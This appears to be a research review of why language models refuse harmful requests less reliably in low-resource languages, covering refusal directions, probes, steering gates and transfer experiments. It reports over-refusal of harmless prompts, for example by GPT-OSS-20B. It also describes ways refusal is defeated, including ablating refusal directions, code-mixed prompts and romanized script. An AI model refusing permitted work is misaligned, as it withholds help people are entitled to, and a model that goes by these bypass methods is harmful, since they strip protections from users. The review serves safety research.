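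A low success rate for attacks can also reflect over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B almost never complied with harmful requests but refused many harmless ones in every language they tested. Commercial models seem to avoid this problem, at least in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of medical questions across nine languages and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the Zulu questions.

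### Recognizing harm and acting on it

As with encoded text, a model that answers a harmful request in Zulu may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and still not refused. The fix depends on which happened, and a model that detects the harm may need only a small adjustment.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and lists several causes of the gap, including uneven pretraining, too few examples of preferred answers in these languages, and poor transfer of safety training from English. Researchers cannot tell these causes apart by looking only at behavior, so they have examined activations. Four studies of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reach seemingly conflicting conclusions.

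### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, built a dataset called PolyRefuse. They took harmful instructions from AdvBench and two other collections, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, then translated them all into 13 more languages with Google Translate. Given 572 harmful prompts in each language, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

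Each language's refusal direction was the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, leaving out harmful prompts that the model was inclined to answer. Ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, usually bringing compliance to around 90% or more. Adding the English direction lowered compliance. In Gemma-2-9B, compliance fell to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

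These models therefore seem to use much the same direction for refusal in all the languages where they refuse reliably. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models still answer some harmful requests because their activations for harmful and harmless prompts are poorly separated. The activations for the harmful prompts that a model answered lay between the two groups. The silhouette score, which measures how well the groups are separated, was highest in English in all three models they measured.

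However, the silhouette scores do not explain the differences between the other languages. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. Although the score was higher for Yoruba than for German, Llama refuses nearly all harmful requests in German and very few in Yoruba. A silhouette score reflects all the ways activations differ, including many unrelated to harm, so two groups can overlap by this measure and still be easy to separate along one direction.

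### Harm signals that do not lead to refusal

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested that possibility in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and sorted them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows the percentage of harmful and harmless prompts that each model refused.

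| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | Harmless | Gemma-2-9B, harmful | Harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 85.6 | 0.9 | 94.5 | 1.7 | 83.5 | 0.6 |
| Medium-resource | 74.4 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 1.6 | 69.8 | 1.1 |
| Low-resource | 28.8 | 13.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 | 32.5 | 5.9 |

On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They also refused harmless prompts more often in low-resource languages, and both differences narrowed the harm gap.

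Aziz and colleagues then computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages, using the activation at the prompt's final token. They chose the layer where ablating this direction reduced refusal most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. In the other languages, harmful prompts still scored higher along this direction than harmless ones. AUROC was above 0.85 in most of these languages and far above chance in all of them, including some in which the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests.

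Harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. Adding the direction to the activations restored much of the missing refusal, and lower-resource languages needed a larger addition. The models seem to represent harm in these languages, but too weakly to trigger refusal.

### Recalibrating with a few examples

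If the main problem is a shift in scores, a few examples from the language should be enough to correct for it. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a method they call a few-shot latent gate, which changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves its parameters alone:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and combine them into a ten-dimensional subspace.
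2. Train a small classifier on activations projected into that subspace, using high-resource examples plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Use the same data to set the threshold $\tau$.
3. When a prompt arrives, compute its classifier score $g(x)$ and change the activation $h$ accordingly:

$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + \lambda \hat v & \text{if } g(x) > \tau,\\ h - (h\cdot \hat v)\,\hat v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

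Here $\hat v$ is the shared high-resource direction, and $\lambda$ is a constant based on typical scores in high-resource languages. The gate pushes prompts it labels harmful toward refusal and removes the harm signal from the rest. The table shows the average harm gap across the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| Model | No gate | Gate with high-resource examples only | Gate with 64 target-language examples added |
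|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The 64 examples made little difference to Qwen and Gemma but were essential for Llama, where the gate did harm without them. With the examples, average refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The average gap between these two rates was 54.5 points for the gate, compared with 33.6 for the best competing steering method using the same data. Examples from one low-resource language often helped in others. In Gemma, a classifier calibrated on a different low-resource language did almost as well as one calibrated on the target language, but in Llama it did much worse.

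Even with the gate, refusal remained about 20 points below the high-resource level. In Gemma, the classifier had labeled 94% of the harmful prompts that still got an answer as harmless, so a better classifier could fix most of these failures. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the harmful prompts that got an answer, and the model answered them even after the gate had added the direction. In Amharic, the worst case, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, yet Qwen still answered more than half of all harmful prompts in the language, so a low score cannot fully explain the failures there.

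The paper's title is therefore too strong. The results show that a complete lack of harm information cannot explain many of the failures, as Aziz and colleagues say in their conclusion, but they do not show that every failure is one of action.

### A signal that mostly disappears

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They translated questions from Do-Not-Answer, an English safety benchmark, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each question with local references and natural phrasing. The resulting dataset is LoDNA.

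For English and for each other language, Oppong and colleagues calculated the displacement from safe to harmful prompts, which is the same difference of means as before. If $r_{\text{en}}$ is the English displacement and $r_\ell$ the displacement in language $\ell$, the retained signal is

$$\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_\ell)\,\frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}.$$

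It is 100% if the two displacements are identical and 0% if they are perpendicular. It is negative if harmful prompts in the other language score lower along the English direction than safe ones do. These are the percentages for the literal translations, measured at the last token of the input at layer 16:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
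| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Every value but one is below 10%, and half are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where the cosine is 0.46 and the Swahili displacement is about 59% as long as the English one. Oppong and colleagues conclude that these models have no language-independent representation of harm.

The study also estimated the probability that the models would begin with a standard refusal phrase, in English or the language of the prompt, which averaged about 1%. This figure may exaggerate the problem because a model can refuse in other words, and these models often repeated the prompt or switched languages. Native speakers who read the outputs found weak understanding of Twi and corrupted script in Amharic, but also a fluent Swahili answer from Mistral that complied with a harmful request. The results therefore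 seem to include failures to understand the language as well as failures to refuse.

### Transfer by degrees

Wang and colleagues' evidence for a universal direction came almost entirely from languages with plenty of text online. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated their procedure on Qwen2.5-14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. The first row of the table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests in each language. The other rows show the same rate after Ivanova ablated a direction computed from one of the languages.

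| Direction ablated | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Refusal in Belarusian is much like refusal in English, and the Belarusian direction eliminates refusal almost as effectively as the English one. The Bashkir direction has no effect in English and makes the model comply less often in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from the two languages with the weakest refusal do not reliably affect refusal in any language. This conclusion understates the effect of the Tajik direction, which nearly triples compliance in Belarusian and raises it from 4.9% to 33.2% in English.

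The procedure may partly explain why the directions are weak. It drops harmful prompts that the model tends to answer, then picks the layer and token position where ablation reduces refusal most. In a language where the model answers around 90% of harmful prompts, few prompts may remain after the first step, and ablation has little refusal to reduce in the second.

Adding the English direction cut compliance from 87.9% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92.0% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse in both languages when the signal is strong enough. Yet the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01 at layer 30, the layer Ivanova used. Those two directions matched best around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English directions matched best around layers 20 to 25. A low cosine at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a language lacks a usable harm signal.

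### How both results can be true

A harm signal can be largely lost by Oppong and colleagues' measure and still rank prompts almost perfectly, as Aziz and colleagues found. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and harmless prompts average (0, 0) in both English and a second language. Harmful prompts average (5, 0) in English and (1, 6) in the second language. The cosine between the two displacements is

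$$\frac{5\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 6}{5\sqrt{1^2+6^2}} \approx 0.16,$$

and the retained signal is $5/25 = 20\%$. By these measures, the second language has lost most of the English signal.

The harmfulness score is the first number alone. Suppose its standard deviation within each group is 0.2. In the second language, harmful prompts score around 1 and harmless ones around 0, with almost no overlap, so AUROC is above 0.999. But if the model refuses only when the score exceeds 3, it refuses nearly every harmful request in English and none in the second language. A threshold of 0.5 would correctly sort about 99% of prompts in the second language.

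AUROC depends on the gap between the groups along one direction, relative to their spread along it. Retained signal depends on the size of that gap relative to the gap in English, and the cosine also depends on every other difference between the groups. In the example, the difference of 6 in the second number lowers the cosine but doesn't affect the ranking. That difference might represent harm in a form specific to the language, or just different wording in the two sets of prompts.

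The value would be negative if the harmful prompts averaged (−1, 6). They would then score below the harmless ones, AUROC would be close to 0, and lowering the threshold would make the model refuse the harmless prompts first. Values such as −0.6% and −1.1% are so close to zero that they may be noise, but the −7.4% for Amharic in Llama is harder to dismiss.

### The remaining conflict

Aziz et al. and Oppong et al. both studied Swahili and Amharic in Llama and Qwen2.5 models of similar size. For Amharic in both models and Swahili in Qwen, one study found that harmful prompts ranked well above harmless ones along a high-resource direction, while the other found that they ranked slightly below harmless ones along the English direction. The studies differ in several ways that could explain these results.

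| Study | Prompts | Reference direction | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PolyRefuse | English and others, one at a time | Chosen for each direction |
| Aziz and colleagues | PolyRefuse, extended | Ten high-resource languages together | Qwen 15, Gemma 20, Llama 10 |
| Oppong and colleagues | LoDNA | English | 16 in every model |
| Ivanova | PolyRefuse, extended | English and others, one at a time | Qwen 30 (14B model) |

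The choice of layer may explain part of the conflict between the results for Llama. Aziz and colleagues found that ablation stopped most refusals only in a band of middle layers, and layer 16 is six layers from their best layer, 10. The choice of layer cannot explain the conflict for Qwen, where the two studies used neighboring layers. The reference direction may matter more, because a direction averaged over ten languages should contain less that is specific to English and so transfer better to other languages.

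The prompts probably matter most. In PolyRefuse, the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, so a direction could separate them partly by topic or style, in any language the model can read. Aziz and colleagues' tests on a separate Indonesian benchmark give some evidence of this. Their classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where requests sound less obviously harmful than a request for a weapon. Any mismatch between the safe questions in English and Hausa could also distort LoDNA's results, because it changes the displacement.

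*Minionese* is a useful check because it pairs each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar length and structure. It trains a separate probe in each of 18 languages and tests the probes on held-out prompts. In languages with moderate resources, including Swahili, AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, even though Qwen and the multilingual model Aya failed to refuse about 95% of harmful Swahili requests. This supports Aziz and colleagues' explanation for Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUROC fell close to chance in the late layers. Aziz and colleagues found a strong signal in Yoruba, but they used middle layers and unmatched prompts, so the signal may fade in later layers or may have come partly from differences between the prompts other than harm.

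*Minionese* found that the directions separating harmful from harmless prompts in the lowest-resource languages were also almost perpendicular to the English ones. This resembles the two-number example, where most of the difference lies outside the direction that refusal depends on. The researchers classified most failures as mixed, meaning both the harm signal and the refusal signal were weak.

All four studies also took their measurements at or near the end of the prompt, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, activations reflect the coming refusal more than the harm. A low score there may therefore mean that the model detected the harm earlier in the prompt, but that this did not lead to a refusal. To find out, researchers need to measure the same prompts at the last token of the user's text as well.

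### Translation and local phrasing

A bad translation can look like a safety failure. If a request for a bomb is mistranslated as a request for a pump, the model is right to answer it, but the prompt is still grouped with the harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues checked for such errors by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals using a text-similarity model. Harmful prompts scored from 88 out of 100 for Khmer to 96 for several European languages. High scores rule out gross errors, but they don't show that a prompt sounds natural or that a speaker would understand it as harmful.

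Ivanova reviewed every translation by hand but is not a native speaker of the three languages, and relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. The check was weakest for Bashkir, which also departed furthest from English. LoDNA has a stronger check because native speakers corrected all its prompts. Even with corrected prompts, the models split Amharic words into many small tokens, which may distort their activations before they process any harm in the request.

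Translated English benchmarks also miss harms that the originals never included. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A translated benchmark is unlikely to include a question about those products, so a model could refuse every request in it and still give this advice.

It is less clear whether local phrasing makes refusal harder. Oppong and colleagues found that the displacements for literal and localized prompts pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines above 0.95. Part of this similarity arises because both displacements start from the same average of safe prompts. Literal versions usually scored higher along the English direction in Hausa and Twi, but the reverse was true for Amharic in Qwen. The estimated chance of a refusal was about 1% for both versions, which left almost no room for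 a difference.

Aziz and colleagues tested the gate on IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark of prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in two forms of Indonesian and three regional languages. Without the gate, the three models refused 6% to 16% of the harmful prompts, and with it they refused 60% to 89%. The classifier missed only 2% to 3% of the prompts about regional sensitivities, but Qwen still answered 39% and Llama 50% after the gate had added the direction, compared with 28% and 38% across the whole benchmark. For these two models, detecting locally specific harms was easier than producing refusals. Aziz and colleagues did not test whether the gate also made the models refuse harmless requests about the same subjects.

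### When resource level is a poor guide

The amount of text available in a language predicts refusal well on average but badly in individual cases. Swahili and Amharic are both low-resource by Aziz and colleagues' definition, yet Gemma refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili and 73% in Amharic, while Qwen refused 23% in Swahili and 4% in Amharic. In *Minionese*, Aya failed to refuse 95% of harmful requests in Swahili but only about 35% on average in five languages with fewer resources. That study counted every response other than a refusal as a successful attack, including any in which the model misunderstood the request.

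Similarity to a high-resource language may help a model refuse harmful requests. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, and Qwen refused far more harmful requests in it than in Yoruba, even though Yoruba has about nine times as many native speakers. The Qwen-Scope team also found that related languages share more toxicity features, which is consistent with this explanation. But Qwen complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, even though Tajik and Persian speakers can understand each other.

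Script may be one reason refusal weakens. Persian uses the Arabic alphabet and Tajik uses Cyrillic, so to a model trained on more Persian than Tajik, Tajik may resemble Persian written in the wrong alphabet. In *Minionese*, writing Korean in Latin letters raised the success rate of attacks to 98% in Aya and 99% in Llama, although both models usually refused the same requests in Korean script. Nobody has tested this explanation for Tajik, but converting the prompts to the Arabic alphabet would be an easy way to do so.

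Mixing languages can also defeat refusal without requiring much knowledge of the rarer language. *Minionese* translated only the words that made a prompt harmful and left the rest in English. Attacks with Yoruba words succeeded 82% of the time on Llama and 62% on Aya. People in many multilingual communities ordinarily mix languages when they write, so a test that uses only fully translated prompts can miss a common kind of input.

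Some apparent exceptions come from the model that judges the responses. Aziz and colleagues' main judge, GPT-4o-mini, found that Llama refused 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 77% in Hebrew, which has less text. When they replaced the judge with PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, the Japanese figure rose by 38 points. PolyGuard did not support Hebrew or most of the low-resource languages. In those languages, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of 600 responses, and most of its errors were answers it had counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates there may be even lower than reported.

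### Diagnosing a failure

A developer who finds that a model answers harmful requests in some language can narrow down the cause with five measurements:

1. *Comprehension.* Ask the model to translate harmful and harmless requests into English. If it often gets them wrong, its refusal rate says little about its safety training.
2. *The harm gap.* Compare refusal of matched harmful and harmless requests in the language and in English. Native speakers should check that each request is still harmful or harmless after translation, and should add some that are specific to the place.
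3. *A probe trained in the language.* Test it on prompts from another source, at several layers and both at the end of the user's text and at the end of the prompt. This shows whether the model encodes harm there at all.
4. *The high-resource direction.* Record both AUROC and the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts. A high AUROC with low scores indicates a shift, and an AUROC below 0.5 indicates a reversal.
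5. *The effect of adding that direction.* Add it to the activations and measure refusal on both kinds of request, since a large enough addition can make a model refuse anything.

| Result | Likely cause | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The model mistranslates many requests | Weak grasp of the language | More training text in the language, or translation before a safety check |
| The language's own probe is near chance at every layer | The model does not recognize the harm | Training that teaches the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the language |
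| The probe works, but the high-resource direction is near chance or reversed | The model encodes harm in a form that its refusals do not use | Refusal examples in the language |
| The high-resource direction ranks prompts well, scores are low, and adding it restores refusal of harmful requests | Shifted threshold | Recalibration with a few dozen labeled examples |
| The direction ranks prompts well, but adding it does not restore refusal | A weak link between the harm signal and refusal | Refusal examples in the language |

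The same language can fall into different rows for different models. Gemma's failures in low-resource languages mostly fit the fourth row, so a developer could start with recalibration, which requires access to the activations but no retraining. The fifth row fits Qwen in Amharic better. A developer who looked only at the high AUROC would choose recalibration, and the model would still answer more than half of the harmful requests.

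## Testing whether refusal learned in one domain spreads to others

Writing refusal examples for every domain missing from the safety data would be slow and expensive, especially in languages such as Amharic. Some of that work may be unnecessary, because refusal learned in one domain can spread to others. Developers can test for this by training a model on some domains, keeping another domain out of the training data entirely, and measuring refusal in that domain. Researchers have run versions of this test on categories of harm and on languages.

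### The held-out test

The test has four steps:

1. Start with a model that follows instructions but rarely refuses. If the model already refuses in the domain of interest, the test cannot separate new refusal from old.
2. Choose a training domain, A, and a held-out domain, B. Remove every example from A that also belongs to B. If B is privacy, for instance, a request for malware that steals personal data has to go.
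3. Train one copy of the model on A and another on the same number of examples from B.
4. Test the starting model and both copies on matched harmful and harmless prompts from B.

The share of the benefit that spreads from A to B is

$$T_{A\to B} = \frac{\Delta_B(\text{trained on } A) - \Delta_B(\text{start})}{\Delta_B(\text{trained on } B) - \Delta_B(\text{start})},$$

where $\Delta_B$ is the harm gap in domain B. Suppose the gap is 0.05 at the start, 0.65 after training on A and 0.85 after training on B. Then $T$ is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. If $T$ is close to 100%, B can probably do without examples of its own. If it is close to zero, B needs them.

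Most of the published studies tested only harmful prompts, so the shares calculated below use the rate of harmful responses instead of the harm gap. These shares cannot show whether the models also began refusing harmless requests.

### Training on harassment or illegal acts alone

The cleanest test on categories of harm comes from Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. After they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions, it gave harmful responses to 92.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a public safety test.

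They then trained copies of this model, each on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety examples. The safety examples came from many categories for the "broad" copies and from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts, for each "narrow" copy.

A larger model wrote the safety answers by repeatedly criticizing and revising the first model's harmful answers in light of a constitution, a list of principles. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote four constitutions. Three express the ethical theories of consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (judging acts by duties), and virtue ethics. The fourth, "subordinate", requires the AI to defer to human authority. Using four constitutions resulted in four broad models and eight narrow ones.

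The held-out category was chemical and biological harm for the harassment models and misinformation for the illegal-acts models. Claude and Gemini each checked 700 candidate training prompts for overlap with the held-out category. They flagged two harassment prompts, which the researchers removed, and no illegal-acts prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over five attempts at each request.

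| Test and training data | Virtue | Subordinate | Consequentialist | Deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All categories** (92.1 before safety training) | | | | |
| Broad | 4.4 | 15.8 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Harassment only | 22.0 | 35.8 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| Illegal acts only | 9.5 | 19.4 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| **Chemical and biological** (97.6 before) | | | | |
| Broad | 8.6 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 7.6 |
| Harassment only | 44.3 | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.7 |
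| **Misinformation** (90.7 before) | | | | |
| Broad | 4.1 | 24.1 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Illegal acts only | 13.3 | 28.9 | 24.4 | 15.2 |

Even the worst narrow model, trained on harassment with the subordinate constitution, gave harmful responses to only 35.8% of all requests, a drop of about 56 percentage points. The models trained only on illegal acts did almost as well as the broad ones. But illegal acts are a wide category, and the researchers screened those prompts only for misinformation, so the results for all categories include subjects the training data may have touched on.

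Refusal clearly spread to categories held out of training. Training on harassment produced 60% to 78% of the broad models' improvement on chemical and biological requests, and training on illegal acts produced 78% to 93% of their improvement on misinformation. The remaining gap can still be an unacceptable risk. The harassment models gave harmful responses to chemical and biological requests two to five times as often as the broad models did, so a developer would still want training examples for that category.

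The wording of the training answers affected how far refusal spread. All the harassment models learned from the same prompts, yet the virtue model gave harmful responses to 9.3% of misinformation requests and the subordinate model to 51.9%. The training answers also gave reasons for refusing. A typical answer to a request for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation explained that harming others is wrong or would violate their dignity. These reasons apply just as well to requests about weapons, so shorter refusals without reasons might spread less.

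Del Pinal and colleagues explain the spread with the "persona selection model", the idea that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and post-training selects one of them. To test this, they asked the models whether they would endorse each of 360 statements about ethics. The deontological model trained on harassment agreed with 96% of the statements typical of deontology, compared with 63% before safety training and 32% for its consequentialist counterpart. The results support the idea that a few hundred examples on one subject can change a model's general outlook, although the subordinate models fitted their expected character less well.

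The study did not measure over-refusal, since every HarmBench request was harmful. The 500 helpful examples probably limited over-refusal, and the models' answers about ethics show that they did not refuse everything. But neither shows how the harassment models would respond to a harmless question about toxic chemicals.

### Transfer among five categories

Two pairs of categories cannot show which categories are hardest to reach. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, compared five, although their models had already had safety training. For each category, they first estimated which output channels in the model's feed-forward layers had most influence on whether it refused. They trained one copy of the model to refuse harmful requests in the category and another to comply, changing only the weights for those channels. They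 then added the difference between the copies to the original weights:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta^+ - \theta^-),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta^+$ the refusing copy, $\theta^-$ the complying copy, and $\alpha$ the strength of the edit. They chose $\alpha$ to raise refusal of harmful prompts while limiting refusal of harmless ones.

The next two tables show how often the edited models refused harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal. Each column is an edit for one category, and each row is a category of test requests. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B:

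| Test category | Before editing | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Hate | 76.2 | 95.0 | 86.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Health | 50.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Legal | 65.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sexual | 67.5 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

And these are the percentages for the smaller Gemma-3-4B:

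| Test category | Before editing | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 63.9 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| Hate | 65.0 | 92.5 | 83.8 | 91.2 | 86.2 | 93.8 |
| Health | 10.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Legal | 30.0 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Sexual | 70.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 |

Every edit raised refusal in every category, but the edit made for a category was often not the one that raised refusal most there. In both models, the hate edit raised refusal of hate requests less than any of the other four edits did. The edits seem to have made the models more likely to refuse in general. If each edit had taught the model to recognize one kind of harm, the matching edit should usually have worked best.

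Refusal of harmless prompts also rose in most cases, from about 1% to as much as 10.8% in Llama and from 0.4% to as much as 11.2% in Gemma. The transfer tables include only harmful requests, so they cannot show how much of the spread was over-refusal.

With every edit except the one for hate, Gemma refused health requests less often than any other kind. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the weak health results to how poorly the original model represents this kind of harm. However, these results appear to come from only ten prompts, so the difference between 50% and 70% is two requests, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

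The channels selected in Llama for any two categories overlapped by 54% to 61% (channels on both lists divided by channels on at least one). Two random selections of the same size would overlap by about 11%. The higher overlap fits the earlier finding that features common to all categories of harm affect refusal more than features specific to one.

### Shared machinery for producing harm

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found similar sharing in the weights that a model uses to write harmful answers. They collected such answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much each weight $W$ contributed. If $L$ is the loss on a harmful answer, which is higher when the model finds the answer less probable, then setting the weight to zero changes the loss by approximately

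$$-W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}.$$

A large positive value means the weight helps the model produce the answer. Orgad and colleagues set the weights with the largest values to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. They needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

To test whether categories share these weights, the researchers selected weights using one category and measured harmful answers in another, after removing prompts that belonged to both. Weights selected using the malware category also affected harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content. The effect was not just extra refusal, because the researchers had disabled refusal and started each answer with a compliant opening.

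Safety training seems to make these weights easier to separate from the rest. In most pretrained models, Orgad and colleagues could not reduce harmful answers much without damaging other abilities, but in the safety-trained versions they could. When they disabled refusal in Olmo 3 7B at different stages of training, the separation mostly disappeared in the supervised fine-tuned model but remained from preference training onward. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, showed no separation with refusal disabled.

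This is only indirect evidence about refusal, because writing a harmful answer and declining to write one depend on largely different weights. Orgad and colleagues were able to impair either ability while leaving the other intact. A model could therefore use the same weights to write about malware and hate speech but have learned to refuse each separately. The safety data for these models also probably covered many categories, so the weights may be shared because of that broad training and not because refusal spread. A more direct experiment would give a model preference training on malware alone and check whether the weights for hate speech also became separable.

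### From English to other languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* applies the held-out test to languages. The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which others had removed refusal by ablating the refusal direction. They then trained these models on harmful requests, using preference training in which the preferred answer was always a refusal. The training data had 2,889 examples in each of 12 European languages, and the test had 1,400 requests per language from the same 14 categories of crime. The table shows the average percentage of requests that received harmful answers.

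| Training languages | 8B model, six high-resource languages | 8B model, six others | 70B model, six high-resource languages | 70B model, six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The "others" are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The paper calls them low-resource, but they have far more text online than Yoruba or Twi. In these languages, training the 70B model on English examples alone produced 88% of the improvement from training on all 12 languages. The remaining gap was large in some cases, since the English-trained model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. For the 8B model, English examples alone worked better than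 the full set, which was 12 times as large.

The paper concludes that training in English is not enough. This is right for the 70B model, but the 8B results don't support it. Neuwinger and colleagues describe the paper more accurately, citing it as showing that English-only training transfers unevenly.

The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. After training in English, it gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests. After training in Latvian, it gave harmful answers to 8.1% of Latvian requests and 35.0% of English requests, the latter down from 74.7%. Refusal also spread more easily between related languages. After training in Spanish, the model gave harmful answers to 1.9% of Portuguese requests and 23.8% of Latvian requests. A developer deciding where to add data therefore needs to know which languages the existing examples are in and how many.

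Refusal probably spread more easily in these models than it would in models that had never learned to refuse. These models had already learned to refuse in several languages. Ablating one direction may have left much of that learning in place, and the new examples could have reconnected it. The study measured general knowledge and fluency but not over-refusal. English-only training also had a side effect in the 8B model, which often stopped replying in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian to users who wrote in those languages.

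Results for other models vary widely. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after training on high-resource languages alone, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to about 1% of requests in a multilingual version of AdvBench, and Qwen3-8B to about 6%. On MultiJail, another multilingual test, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 23% of requests.

### Reasoning as a way across formats

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, could extend refusal to new formats in a different way. A model that first decodes or translates a request can then judge the plain version, which is much closer to its safety data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that uses this kind of reasoning. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gave the model the relevant safety rules with each prompt, collected answers whose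 reasoning referred to the rules, and fine-tuned the model on those answers with the rules removed from the prompts. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring answers against the rules.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks how to take payments that the police cannot trace. The request is in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The model, o1, decodes the request, compares it with the rules and refuses.

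The researchers also restricted the safety data and then tested languages and encodings that it left out. OpenAI's announcement reports strong generalization to situations outside the safety data but gives no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, points out that OpenAI tested jailbreaks designed for models without this training, so attacks aimed at the reasoning itself might work better. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

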